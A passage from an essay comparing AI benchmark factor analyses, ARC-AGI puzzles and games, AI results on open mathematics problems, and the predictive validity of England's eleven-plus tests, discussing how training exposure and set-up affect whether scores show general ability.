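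They had expected to find a general factor above four broad abilities from the theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields. That model failed because it gave some quantities negative variances, which is impossible. A simpler model fitted acceptably, with a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. A set of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor.

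The general factor explains more of the variance than the human one, which usually explains 40 to 50%. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because the tests were long and reliable, so chance errors weakened the correlations very little. But six shorter tests still correlated at 0.63 on average. The tests also covered a narrow range, with nothing on spatial ability, memory or speed. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU and so used lettered options. Many of the older models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested scored no better than chance in that format, so some of the general factor may be skill with the format.

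Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. (Krakauer reports that they decided on achievement.) They are cautious mainly because Gignac had argued earlier that an intelligence test must be new to the candidate. They also cite a challenge from the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who argued that winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 did not show that IBM's Watson was intelligent, because its makers had built it for that quiz. Detterman wanted experts to give computers a set of intelligence tests written for the occasion. Ilić and Gignac had only existing benchmarks, so strong correlations among them couldn't meet that challenge.

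Later analyses used other models and tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, compared results across the subjects in MMLU. The table shows how these compare with Krakauer's analysis and with the one by Kearns:

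| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, nine from MMLU | General factor with 65.6% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 widely used benchmarks | One factor with 75% of the variance |
| Xie and colleagues | 4,272 | 56 MMLU subjects | Median correlation of 0.92 between subjects |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming | First component with 90% of the variance |
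| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks, mostly reasoning puzzles | Largest factor with 72% of the variance that the factors explained together |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods count variance differently. But benchmark scores correlate positively with one another in every sample, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to one particular set of models or tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues concluded that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. They also gave up to ten models picture puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on other benchmarks, which could mean that the general factor doesn't extend to such puzzles. But with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

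### Related models and release dates

The thousands of models in Xie and colleagues' sample are not independent cases, because about 98% were variants that members of the public had made, mostly from a small set of base models. If one base model is better than another in most subjects, its hundreds of variants will usually be better in those subjects too. An education researcher who tested 4,000 children from a dozen schools would face the same problem, with only a dozen schools to show whether good teaching in English goes with good teaching in arithmetic.

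Ilić and Gignac removed models partly for this reason, and found much the same result with 591 models as with 2,415. But they used scores, names and parameter counts to decide which models to remove, so two models with different names could still have come from the same base.

When a sample covers models from several years, their scores also correlate because later models are better at almost everything. In a group of children aged five to sixteen, reading ability and running speed would correlate strongly because both improve with age, even if fast runners read no better than slow runners of the same age. If age accounted for 80% of the variance in each and nothing else connected them, they would correlate at 0.8.

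Krakauer tested this explanation on the 19 models by estimating a steady yearly improvement for each benchmark and subtracting it. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release dates therefore explain some of the pattern, but most of it remains. The adjustment can't remove differences between large and small models released on the same date, such as the three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.

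### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer also compared models from different periods on four benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH and the programming exercises in HumanEval:

| Release dates | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that developers first took the same approach, building larger networks and training them on more text, and then began to specialise. Some, for example, developed models that reason at length before answering, while others concentrated on programming.

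The 64% is very weak evidence because it rests on only four models. Krakauer repeatedly shuffled the scores on each benchmark to see what chance could produce. With seven models, the first component accounted for 64% or more in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models, this would happen by chance more often. The drop from 92% to 80% is stronger evidence, but it still compares eight models with seven.

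Saturation could also explain a fall in the correlations between benchmarks. By late 2024 the leading models had little room to improve on MMLU or GSM8K. When models score almost equally on a test, small errors and quirks of particular questions account for more of the remaining differences. The correlations can then fall even if the models have not become more specialised.

Krakauer subtracted the first component from models' scores on five benchmarks and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average. He interpreted this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction almost guarantees such a correlation. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five quantities with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation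 of −0.25.

The remainders for MATH still correlated positively with those for a test of graduate-level science, as did the remainders for GSM8K with those for HumanEval. This suggests that some benchmarks group together in ways the general factor doesn't explain, though a shuffling test did not confirm a second component.

### Does model size explain the general factor?

Kearns argues that the general factor is mainly a proxy for model size. Across 19 tasks, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of parameters, so size explains some of it. But 0.48 is about the average for human mental tests, so a considerable general factor could remain among models of equal size.

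A further result is not good evidence that model size created the dominant factor in the scores, though it seemed to support Kearns's argument more strongly. In the simplest analysis, this factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. When Kearns added model size to the analysis and rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been an illusion. But rescaling the scores without adding size gave almost the same division, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have divided the factor.

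A network's size is also hard to separate from the amount of text it was trained on. Ilić and Gignac cite research which found that developers make the best use of computing power when they increase parameters and training text in equal proportion. A developer with ten times the computing power would then build a network about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text. The larger network can learn more complicated patterns, and the extra text covers more of the material in the benchmarks. Adjusting for computing power would therefore remove some real ability along with the effect of exposure, and both would remain without the adjustment.

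Giving models equal practice on each benchmark strengthens the single component, but it doesn't settle whether that component reflects general ability or training exposure, because the models still differ in their pretraining text.

### Separating a shared mechanism from shared text

Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that comes from a shared mechanism, such as network design or training method, from one that comes from shared text or steady improvement over time. He looked for a mechanism by checking whether the same benchmarks grouped together in two periods, and found that some did. But developers in both periods trained on overlapping collections of web text, so stable groups could also come from the text. Kearns acknowledges that scores from existing models can't show causes, and suggests intervening in the models instead.

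The most direct test would be to train models from scratch on randomly chosen texts. Researchers could divide a collection into 50 subjects and give each of 200 small models ordinary prose plus 25 subjects picked at random. All the models would have the same design, size, computing power and total amount of text. If the correlation between law and chemistry scores among existing models comes mainly from differences in the amount of text, it should almost disappear among these models. If chemistry text also raised law scores, that would show that its benefits extend beyond chemistry.

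One experiment on choosing pretraining text compared two models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text. The model trained on text like MMLU did better on MMLU, and the one trained on text like HellaSwag did better on HellaSwag, which is the opposite of a positive manifold. But text chosen to resemble a wide range of benchmarks also raised scores on other benchmarks, so some of what the models learned was more generally useful. Thomson's theory would predict both results if some benchmarks share many elements and others share few.

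Researchers would also need to vary the mechanism. They could compare two network designs, each with and without chemistry text, on chemistry problems that supply all the necessary facts. The following scores are invented to show how the results could differ:

| Version | If the better design only learns more from each text | If it also improves a shared ability to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design, no chemistry text | 30% | 30% |
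| Standard design, chemistry text | 50% | 50% |
| Better design, no chemistry text | 30% | 42% |
| Better design, chemistry text | 60% | 65% |

The two explanations differ most for the model that has the better design but was trained without chemistry text. A gain in its chemistry score would suggest that the design had improved something useful beyond the subjects in its training.

Researchers could also disable small parts of a trained model one at a time and retest it on many benchmarks. If disabling one part lowered every score, that would suggest a shared mechanism. If each part affected a different handful of benchmarks, the network would look more like Thomson's collection of elements. The researchers would have to check that the model could still read the questions, because losing that skill would lower every score even if the model's reasoning were unaffected.

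The training experiment has a similar difficulty. Even without chemistry text, a model could learn about proportions from cookery and about gases from physics, and a better-designed model might learn more from those texts. A stricter test would need problems whose rules appear nowhere in the training text, like the sentences in an unknown language that Thomson gave to the Northumberland children.

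## Tests on problems that were never taught

Godfrey Thomson wanted to see how Northumberland children dealt with something new, so he gave them sentences in a language that almost none of them knew. AI researchers have tried the same approach with visual puzzles, games without instructions, and unsolved problems in mathematics. If the tested material wasn't in a model's training data, exposure to it can't explain a good score, but a problem that is new in some ways can still be familiar in others.

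### Degrees of novelty

Suppose children have practised a problem in which Maria has 12 apples and gives away a third of them. An examiner could move away from it in several steps:

| What is new | Example | What earlier practice could still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Maria has 51 apples | The whole method |
| Wording | A baker sells one loaf in every three | The method, once the candidate recognises the problem |
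| Rules | Maria counts in nines, so she writes twelve apples as "13" | The idea of a third, but not the usual meaning of the digits |
| Kind of problem | A game whose goal the candidate must discover by playing | General habits, such as changing one thing at a time |
| Answer | A conjecture that nobody has settled | Techniques from related proofs |

Changing a problem's numbers or wording can expose a memorised answer, but it doesn't expose practice at that type of problem. Changing the rule is a stricter test, because the practised method then gives a wrong answer.

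No problem is new in every respect. Even Thomson's test required children to read English and to assume that a word keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet published ARC-AGI in 2019 as a test of intelligence, which he defined as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

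In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first pair might show a green ring on a black background, then the same ring with the squares inside it turned yellow. The next pair has two green boxes. The closed box is filled with yellow, while the one with a gap in its side stays the same. This second pair shows that only enclosed squares change, whereas the first pair would also fit a rule that every green shape gets a yellow middle. The test grid has several shapes, some closed and some open, and the solver must colour every square correctly.

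Solving the puzzle requires understanding inside and outside, but no knowledge of a school subject. Children typically acquire all the necessary concepts before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Every puzzle has a different rule, and the makers keep the official test puzzles private. Two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%.

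Computers did much worse. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. But *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the 2020 entries between them solved 49% of the puzzles, so this kind of search could solve nearly half. Four competitions had also used the same 100 private puzzles and reported about 10,000 scores to the entrants. A team that submits two versions of a program and keeps the one with the higher score has learned something about the private puzzles without seeing them.

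In 2024 the best competition entry passed 50% by training a model further on each puzzle's examples before it answered. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the competitions, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People take about five minutes on each of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the original. That year's winning entry scored 24%. In December 2026 the winner scored 91.25%, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*).

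### Practice on lookalike puzzles

Keeping test puzzles private stops a model from training on those exact puzzles, but not on similar ones. A developer can have a model invent and solve more puzzles in the same style, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that this process can produce millions of puzzles. A private puzzle will then often resemble something in the training data, much as a new verbal reasoning paper will contain familiar types of question for a child who has worked through many others.

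The foundation believes that this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Language models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the instructions had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC-AGI data must be well represented in its training, but they couldn't tell how much this had raised its score. A model could also learn the colour code from web pages about ARC-AGI without training on the puzzles. The evidence is clearer for NVARC, the 2025 competition winner, whose makers openly relied on generated puzzles.

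A program called CompressARC has no training before it is given a puzzle. It starts with about 76,000 random numbers and adjusts them using only that puzzle. It solved 20% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Training exposure can't explain those successes, but CompressARC can't do anything except solve such puzzles. A test can therefore exclude exposure almost completely and still measure a narrow skill.

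### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares, presses a key or clicks on a square, and sees what changes. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one maze-like game, tu93, the player has to work out how to move, what happens on meeting a guard, and how the patrols travel.

The designers tried to make practice less useful. They published only 25 games and made the 110 private ones harder, with different rules. They also checked for pairs of games that were too alike, meaning that one program could solve both with at most half the code of two separate programs.

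The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who finished the same level:

level score = (people's actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model can earn a small bonus for using fewer actions than people. If people needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 gets 25%, and one that needed 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so a model that finishes only the first of five levels, in the same number of actions as people, gets a fifteenth of the marks, about 7%.

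Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people can solve each one. A typical person might not solve them all.

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score had reached 7.78% by July. Then it rose steeply, according to Faisal and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

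| Model and date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Developer's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries only its written notes from one move to the next. The developer's set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning, so some of the early failures came from losing that reasoning rather than from an inability to work out the rules. But even three times Sol's July score would have been far below the human standard.

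With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That is strong evidence of quick learning within each game. But the action count includes only experience of the task, while Chollet's formula for intelligence also divides by what a system knew beforehand, so the count isn't a full measure of intelligence in his sense. Training on thousands of similar games would make a model look more efficient, and outsiders can't rule out such training because they can't inspect the training data of commercial models.

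Other experiments show how much suitable preparation can help. Researchers working with the foundation wrote software to guide models through a few of the public games. With one program, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues used a more general method, in which the model writes a game's rules as a computer program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this method and 13% without it. The model itself was unchanged, so it could already do most of the steps but needed people to tell it how to approach the games. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra was inventing its own shorthand for each game's objects and rules.

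### Familiar problems with altered rules

Another way to test for practised methods is to change the rules of a familiar task. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 36 is 81. If the numbers are in base nine, where the left-hand digit counts nines instead of tens, the answer is 82. A candidate who understands how carrying works can adapt, while one who has learned only the usual procedure will probably answer 81.

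Researchers can disguise a language in a similar way. A modern language model has probably been trained on plenty of text in the Indian language that Thomson used, so it could translate the sentences without solving the puzzle. To prevent this, an examiner could replace each letter with another throughout, so that "Das gaz napo" became "Pog lok mobu". Every "das" would become "pog", so anyone could still match the words by comparing sentences, but the model's training in the language would help it much less.

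*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) recommends controlled changes of this kind to ARC-AGI puzzles. Some changes would keep the underlying rule and others would alter it, and researchers would check whether the model's behaviour changed to match. In the puzzle about green boxes, making the boxes red should not affect how a solver fills them. But if the examples showed yellow only in the boxes with gaps, the solver's answers should reverse.

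A lower score under new rules doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding, since most adults would also make more mistakes in base nine. Giving both versions to people would allow for this:

extra fall = model's fall − people's fall

Suppose a model drops from 95% to 70% when the rules change, while people drop from 90% to 75%. The model loses only 10 points more than people do, but someone who saw only the model's scores might attribute all 25 lost points to its dependence on familiar rules. The same comparison would help explain the results on the altered software tasks in MaxxBench, where two models lost 13 and 16 points. If programmers found the altered tasks as easy as the originals, the models' losses would be unlikely to come from added difficulty.

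People have practised ordinary arithmetic for years too, so any extra fall in the model's score shows only that it depends on familiar rules more than people do. Base-nine sums also stop testing a new rule once a developer has trained the model on thousands of them.

### A result that contradicted expectations

Unsolved problems have an advantage over puzzles and games because no one has an answer to leak. In October 2026, AI models settled one of the best-known questions about how quickly computers can solve problems.

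The question concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem that starts with a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", with up to three options in each. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables meets every condition. Trying every choice for n variables takes 2ⁿ checks, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Mathematicians had found faster methods, but the exponent was always some fixed fraction of n.

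In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no method could ever do better than this. In symbols, there is some number c above zero such that:

time needed for 3-SAT ≥ 2^(c × n)

To refute it, someone had to find a method whose exponent eventually became smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) provides one. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. An OpenAI model independently found another. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), describes OpenAI's exponent as growing in proportion to:

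n × log(log n) ÷ √(log n)

The part after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so whatever the value of c, the exponent is below c × n for large enough problems. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The new method doesn't make 3-SAT easier to solve in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But finding a method with no practical use can still require original reasoning.

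The models could not have recalled the refutation, because none existed. On related questions, a model that only repeated what it had read would have been wrong. One such question is how quickly a computer can tell whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier saying that experts widely believed the known method was close to the best possible. AI has since refuted that conjecture too.

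### FrontierMath and the gap before open problems

Before late 2026, it was reasonable to expect models to do much worse on open problems than on problems with known answers. FrontierMath is a benchmark of 338 problems with known answers that a computer can check. Mathematicians wrote the problems for Epoch AI, a research group, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The 43 hardest form a separate set called Tier 4.

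Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had forecast a top score of 32% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98% for that model. Corrections to the benchmark could account for part of the rise, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that errors in 42% of the problems were corrected in June 2026.

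Item exposure is also possible. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and their solutions, but Epoch AI has held some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems that Epoch AI held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The differences go in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. They provide no evidence that access to the solutions raised the scores, although with so few problems a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. On one Tier 4 problem, however, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

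Epoch AI also has a set of unsolved problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them, although it could solve half the problems in Tiers 1–3. Todd had expected AI to take longer to get from solving hard problems with known answers to producing new insight. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and in November Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude.

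### What the solved problems leave open

The astrophysicist Adam Frank accepts that these results are an achievement, but in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) he points out that people gave the models both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT lists 92 references, on subjects as far apart as tensor networks and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. A model's training data can include far more of this literature than any one specialist has read. The new refutation may therefore have relied mostly on familiar methods.

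Human mathematicians also learn their methods from earlier work, so this isn't a reason to deny that the models reasoned. It matters more for comparisons, because by Chollet's definition a mathematician who proved the same theorem after far less training would be more intelligent than the model, other things being equal.

We also hear mainly about the successes. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), OpenAI's October release contained 372 papers. If each paper contains the solution to one problem, the models' success rate would be 74% if they had tried 500 problems, but under 4% if they had tried 10,000. Even 4% would be impressive on problems that people had failed to solve, but it would suggest a much lower chance of solving the next one. FrontierMath has a fixed list of problems, so failures count, but the people who wrote the problems already know the answers. A fixed list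 of unsolved problems, with every attempt recorded, avoids both weaknesses.

How far the ability extends beyond mathematics is the hardest thing to judge. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI reasoning is reliable where the training text covers a field well and a program can check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. Developers can generate problems, check the proofs automatically and train on the correct ones for as long as they can pay for the computing. There is no such automatic check for a historian weighing two unreliable witnesses or a manager trying to calm a dispute.

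GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, yet under the standard set-up it scored under 8% on games that ordinary people could finish. We would be astonished if a human mathematician did so badly on these games. OpenAI attributes the low score to the set-up, and the gains from preserved reasoning partly support this explanation.

GPT-6 Astra is much better evidence for a general ability. Under its developer's set-up, the same model scores nearly full marks on both research mathematics and games whose rules it has to discover, and remembered answers are very unlikely to explain its results on the private games. The fact that the ability came from training doesn't make it less general. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues placed machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation "firmly within the realm of science fiction", a judgement that looked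 much weaker by the end of the year.

Their narrower point about practice has held up better. The open problems that AI solved were mostly in mathematics, and the ARC-AGI-3 games also have fixed rules and a clear way to win. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) dates a preview of ARC-AGI-3 to July 2025, so developers had 14 months in which they could train models on similar games before GPT-6 Astra's results. A sceptic can accept all these results and still expect the models to do worse where practice material is scarce and answers can't be marked automatically.

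The best evidence of whether models have general ability would be their scores on the day a new kind of test appears, before any developer can respond to it. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If current models have general ability, they should do reasonably well at once. But the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a low score on the first day would partly reflect that selection. A fairer trial would use tasks from many fields, written without checking which ones the models fail, and give them to people and models on the same day.

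## What eleven-plus and benchmark scores predict

A grammar school wants to know which children will do well in its lessons, and a company choosing an AI model wants to know whether the model will do the company's work. If a score predicts those results well, neither may care how much of the score comes from ability and how much from exposure. This partly answers the argument that exposure spoils test scores.

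Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later result that matters. Researchers usually report it as the correlation between the two. A score that reflects both ability and exposure can have high predictive validity, because exposure may help with the later task too. A model that has trained on a lot of tax law will probably answer routine tax questions better than an equally able model that hasn't.

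In the simple model of ability plus exposure, suppose the two vary equally and are uncorrelated, and leave out chance errors. Someone could forecast later performance from the ordinary score, or from an adjusted score that left only ability:

| Later task | Correlation with the ordinary score | Correlation with the adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar work, where the same exposure helps just as much | 1.00 | 0.71 |
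| Unfamiliar work, where only ability helps | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Adjusting for exposure therefore improves the forecast for unfamiliar work and worsens it for familiar work. An accurate forecast also doesn't prove that a test measures ability. A child whose parents paid for a tutor before the eleven-plus may have a tutor at grammar school too, and the score would then forecast good results partly because the tutoring continued.

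### How selection hides a good forecast

A grammar school can compare eleven-plus scores with later schoolwork only for the children it admitted. Hewitt (1955), in *Late development between the ages of 11 and 14*, made this comparison for a boys' grammar school that selected on three equally weighted Moray House tests. Among the boys admitted at eleven, the average correlation between the selection examination and school results at about fourteen was only 0.355.

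That figure makes the examination look worse than it was. The school took about 10% of the age group, so the boys' scores were all high and fairly close together. Small differences between them counted for little beside illness, effort and chance. Psychologists call this range restriction, and they can estimate what the correlation would be across the whole age group:

corrected correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

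Here r is the correlation among the selected children, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the whole age group divided by the standard deviation among those selected. If the boys were exactly the top tenth of a normal distribution, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 0.41 times that of the whole group, so u would be about 2.43. With r at 0.355, the corrected correlation is 0.863 ÷ 1.272, or about 0.68.

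The correction assumes that each extra point at eleven goes with the same average gain at fourteen for weak and strong pupils, and that results scatter equally around that average. Nobody could check these assumptions, because the rejected boys weren't in the same classes taking the same examinations. The 0.68 is a rough estimate, but it is probably closer to the examination's real predictive power than 0.355.

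### How many children went to the wrong school

Even a correlation of 0.68 leaves room for many mistakes. Suppose grammar schools admit the top fifth of children on a test at eleven, and the "right" children are those who would be in the top fifth on a later examination. With normal distributions, the results would be:

| Correlation between the test and the later result | Places that go to the right children | All children in the wrong type of school |
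|---|---|---|
| 0 (drawing lots) | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 10% |

Half of the misplaced children are in grammar schools and half are outside them. Many are close to the line, where it may not matter much which child gets the place. But the table also shows that mistakes are hard to avoid. Even a correlation of 0.9, which would be remarkable over several years, would misplace one child in ten.

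Selection at eleven admitted some boys to Hewitt's school who went on to fail and excluded others who could have succeeded there. Judged by their third-year results, 25% of the boys admitted at eleven had failed. Over three years, the school also took in older boys who had not won a place at eleven. Of these, 32 had scored below a generous borderline zone, meant to include 95% of the boys whose true score might have equalled the pass mark. Only a quarter of the 32 failed, the same proportion as among those admitted at eleven. The 24 who succeeded equalled 12% of the ordinary intake, and Hewitt thought some of the late entrants could go on to university.

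These boys were chosen because they were doing well, so other boys with the same scores at eleven would probably have done worse. Even so, chance errors on the day of the test can't easily explain 24 successes from so far below the pass mark. Hewitt thought that many of the boys had changed after eleven, and that the area needed a way for pupils to transfer from secondary modern schools.

Chance on the day matters more for children near the cut-off. Two grammar schools in North Yorkshire gave candidates two tests a week apart and used each child's best scores. FFT Education Datalab, a research organisation, compared the two sittings at one of the schools, Ermysted's. The two verbal reasoning tests had a correlation of 0.89, but 22 of the 107 highest scorers on each test were not among the top 107 on the other. For the non-verbal tests, the correlation was 0.85 and the number of such children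 was 21.

These figures measure reliability, which is how closely two versions of a test agree. Reliability limits how accurately one sitting can predict later results, but it doesn't show which children went on to do well. If chance errors are independent, a test whose versions correlate at 0.89 can't correlate above √0.89, or about 0.94, with any later result. The North Yorkshire verbal papers had 80 questions and lasted 50 minutes, so they were probably more reliable than Kent's shorter papers. In Kent, Datalab found that 8% of the children who passed were one mark away from failing.

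### Reasoning and attainment papers as forecasts

English and arithmetic papers have an advantage in predicting grammar school results, because the school will go on teaching those subjects. But a child who does badly in them at eleven can catch up. Hewitt suggested that boys who failed at eleven but later succeeded had often been weak with words and later overcame this. That weakness could have lowered their marks in verbal reasoning as well as English, so Hewitt's suggestion isn't a reason to prefer the reasoning paper.

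A reasoning paper could be the better predictor where primary schools are very unequal, which was why Thomson wanted one in Northumberland, but coaching can remove that advantage. Kent's private schools had a lead in reasoning, and *The role of the eleven-plus test papers and appeals* found a similar lead within the state sector for primary schools with fewer poor pupils. If preparation caused these leads and its effect soon faded, the reasoning marks would predict better results than the children went on to achieve.

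The choice between the papers matters less when examiners use both. Suppose each paper correlates at 0.6 with later results and at 0.7 with the other paper. Their average then correlates at about 0.65 with later results. If the papers correlated at 0.9 with each other, the average would correlate at only about 0.62 with later results. A second paper is most useful when it predicts later results well and measures something the first does not.

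Examiners can also waste information from several papers by setting a minimum score on each. In 2015 Kent required a total of 320 over three papers and at least 106 on each. That year 7,804 children reached the total, but a third of them, 2,616, missed the minimum on at least one paper. A minimum makes sense if a pupil who is weak in mathematics can't cope at grammar school however good their English is. Otherwise, it can rule out a child who reached the total but had a bad half-hour on one paper.

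### When the school affects the result

The schools pupils attend after the eleven-plus may produce part of the difference in their later examination results. This could be true even if everyone who passed did better than everyone who failed, which would make the test look like a perfect predictor.

In the research that the Kent study reviews, pupils at grammar schools gained between a third and two-thirds of a grade in each subject compared with similar pupils at comprehensive schools. Pupils at secondary moderns lost perhaps a tenth of a grade, although some studies found no clear loss. If those averages apply to children near the pass mark, two equally able children on either side of it could finish between 0.4 and 0.8 of a grade apart in every subject. Anyone who checked the eleven-plus against their later grades would count that difference as a correct prediction.

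The estimates are uncertain because areas that kept grammar schools differ from areas that abolished them, and one grammar school pupil in five crosses a local authority border to get to school. One comparison of children born in 1958 found that the most able did better in selective areas. But children in those areas had also made faster progress at primary school, before selection could have affected their lessons, so the areas may have differed in other ways. A real effect is still plausible, because grammar schools have fewer inexperienced teachers than secondary moderns and more teachers with a degree in the subject they teach.

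Even a forecast free of this problem wouldn't justify selection. Suppose one child would average grade 7 at a comprehensive and 7.3 at a grammar school, and another would average 5 and 5.6. The eleven-plus could correctly predict that the first child would get higher grades than the second at either school. The first child would then get the place, although the second would gain twice as much from it. To defend selection by its benefits, we would need to know how much each child gains from a grammar school, which a correlation between test scores and later grades doesn't measure.

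Companies choosing AI models face a milder version of this problem. If a company gives the highest-scoring model its best software tools and most patient staff, the model's success will partly reflect that support. But the company can give two models the same task under the same conditions, which no education authority could do with a child's schooling.

### Forecasting one benchmark from others

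Several newer benchmarks imitate paid work. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks supplied by workers in 44 occupations. It might be a better basis for hiring decisions than examination questions, but only if it provides information that the academic benchmarks don't.

Zhu (2026) investigated this in *One Capability or Many?*, using data from Artificial Analysis's public ranking, captured on 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at one setting, such as low or high reasoning effort.) Four benchmarks imitated paid work or practical tasks with software tools: GDPval, a version of Terminal-Bench, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. The main analysis used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve. Zhu set the hypotheses and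 pass marks before starting and reported the two hypotheses that failed.

Zhu tested whether the four work benchmarks had something in common that they didn't share with the other eight. They did not by the rule Zhu had chosen, which required a second factor to account for more variance than chance would normally produce in a table of that size. That threshold was equivalent to the variance of 1.57 benchmarks, and the second factor accounted for 0.91.

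A predictive test gave a different answer. Zhu hid the scores on one work benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, using some models to fit the prediction and different ones to check it. One prediction used a simple average of the eleven benchmarks, and another used three separate factors:

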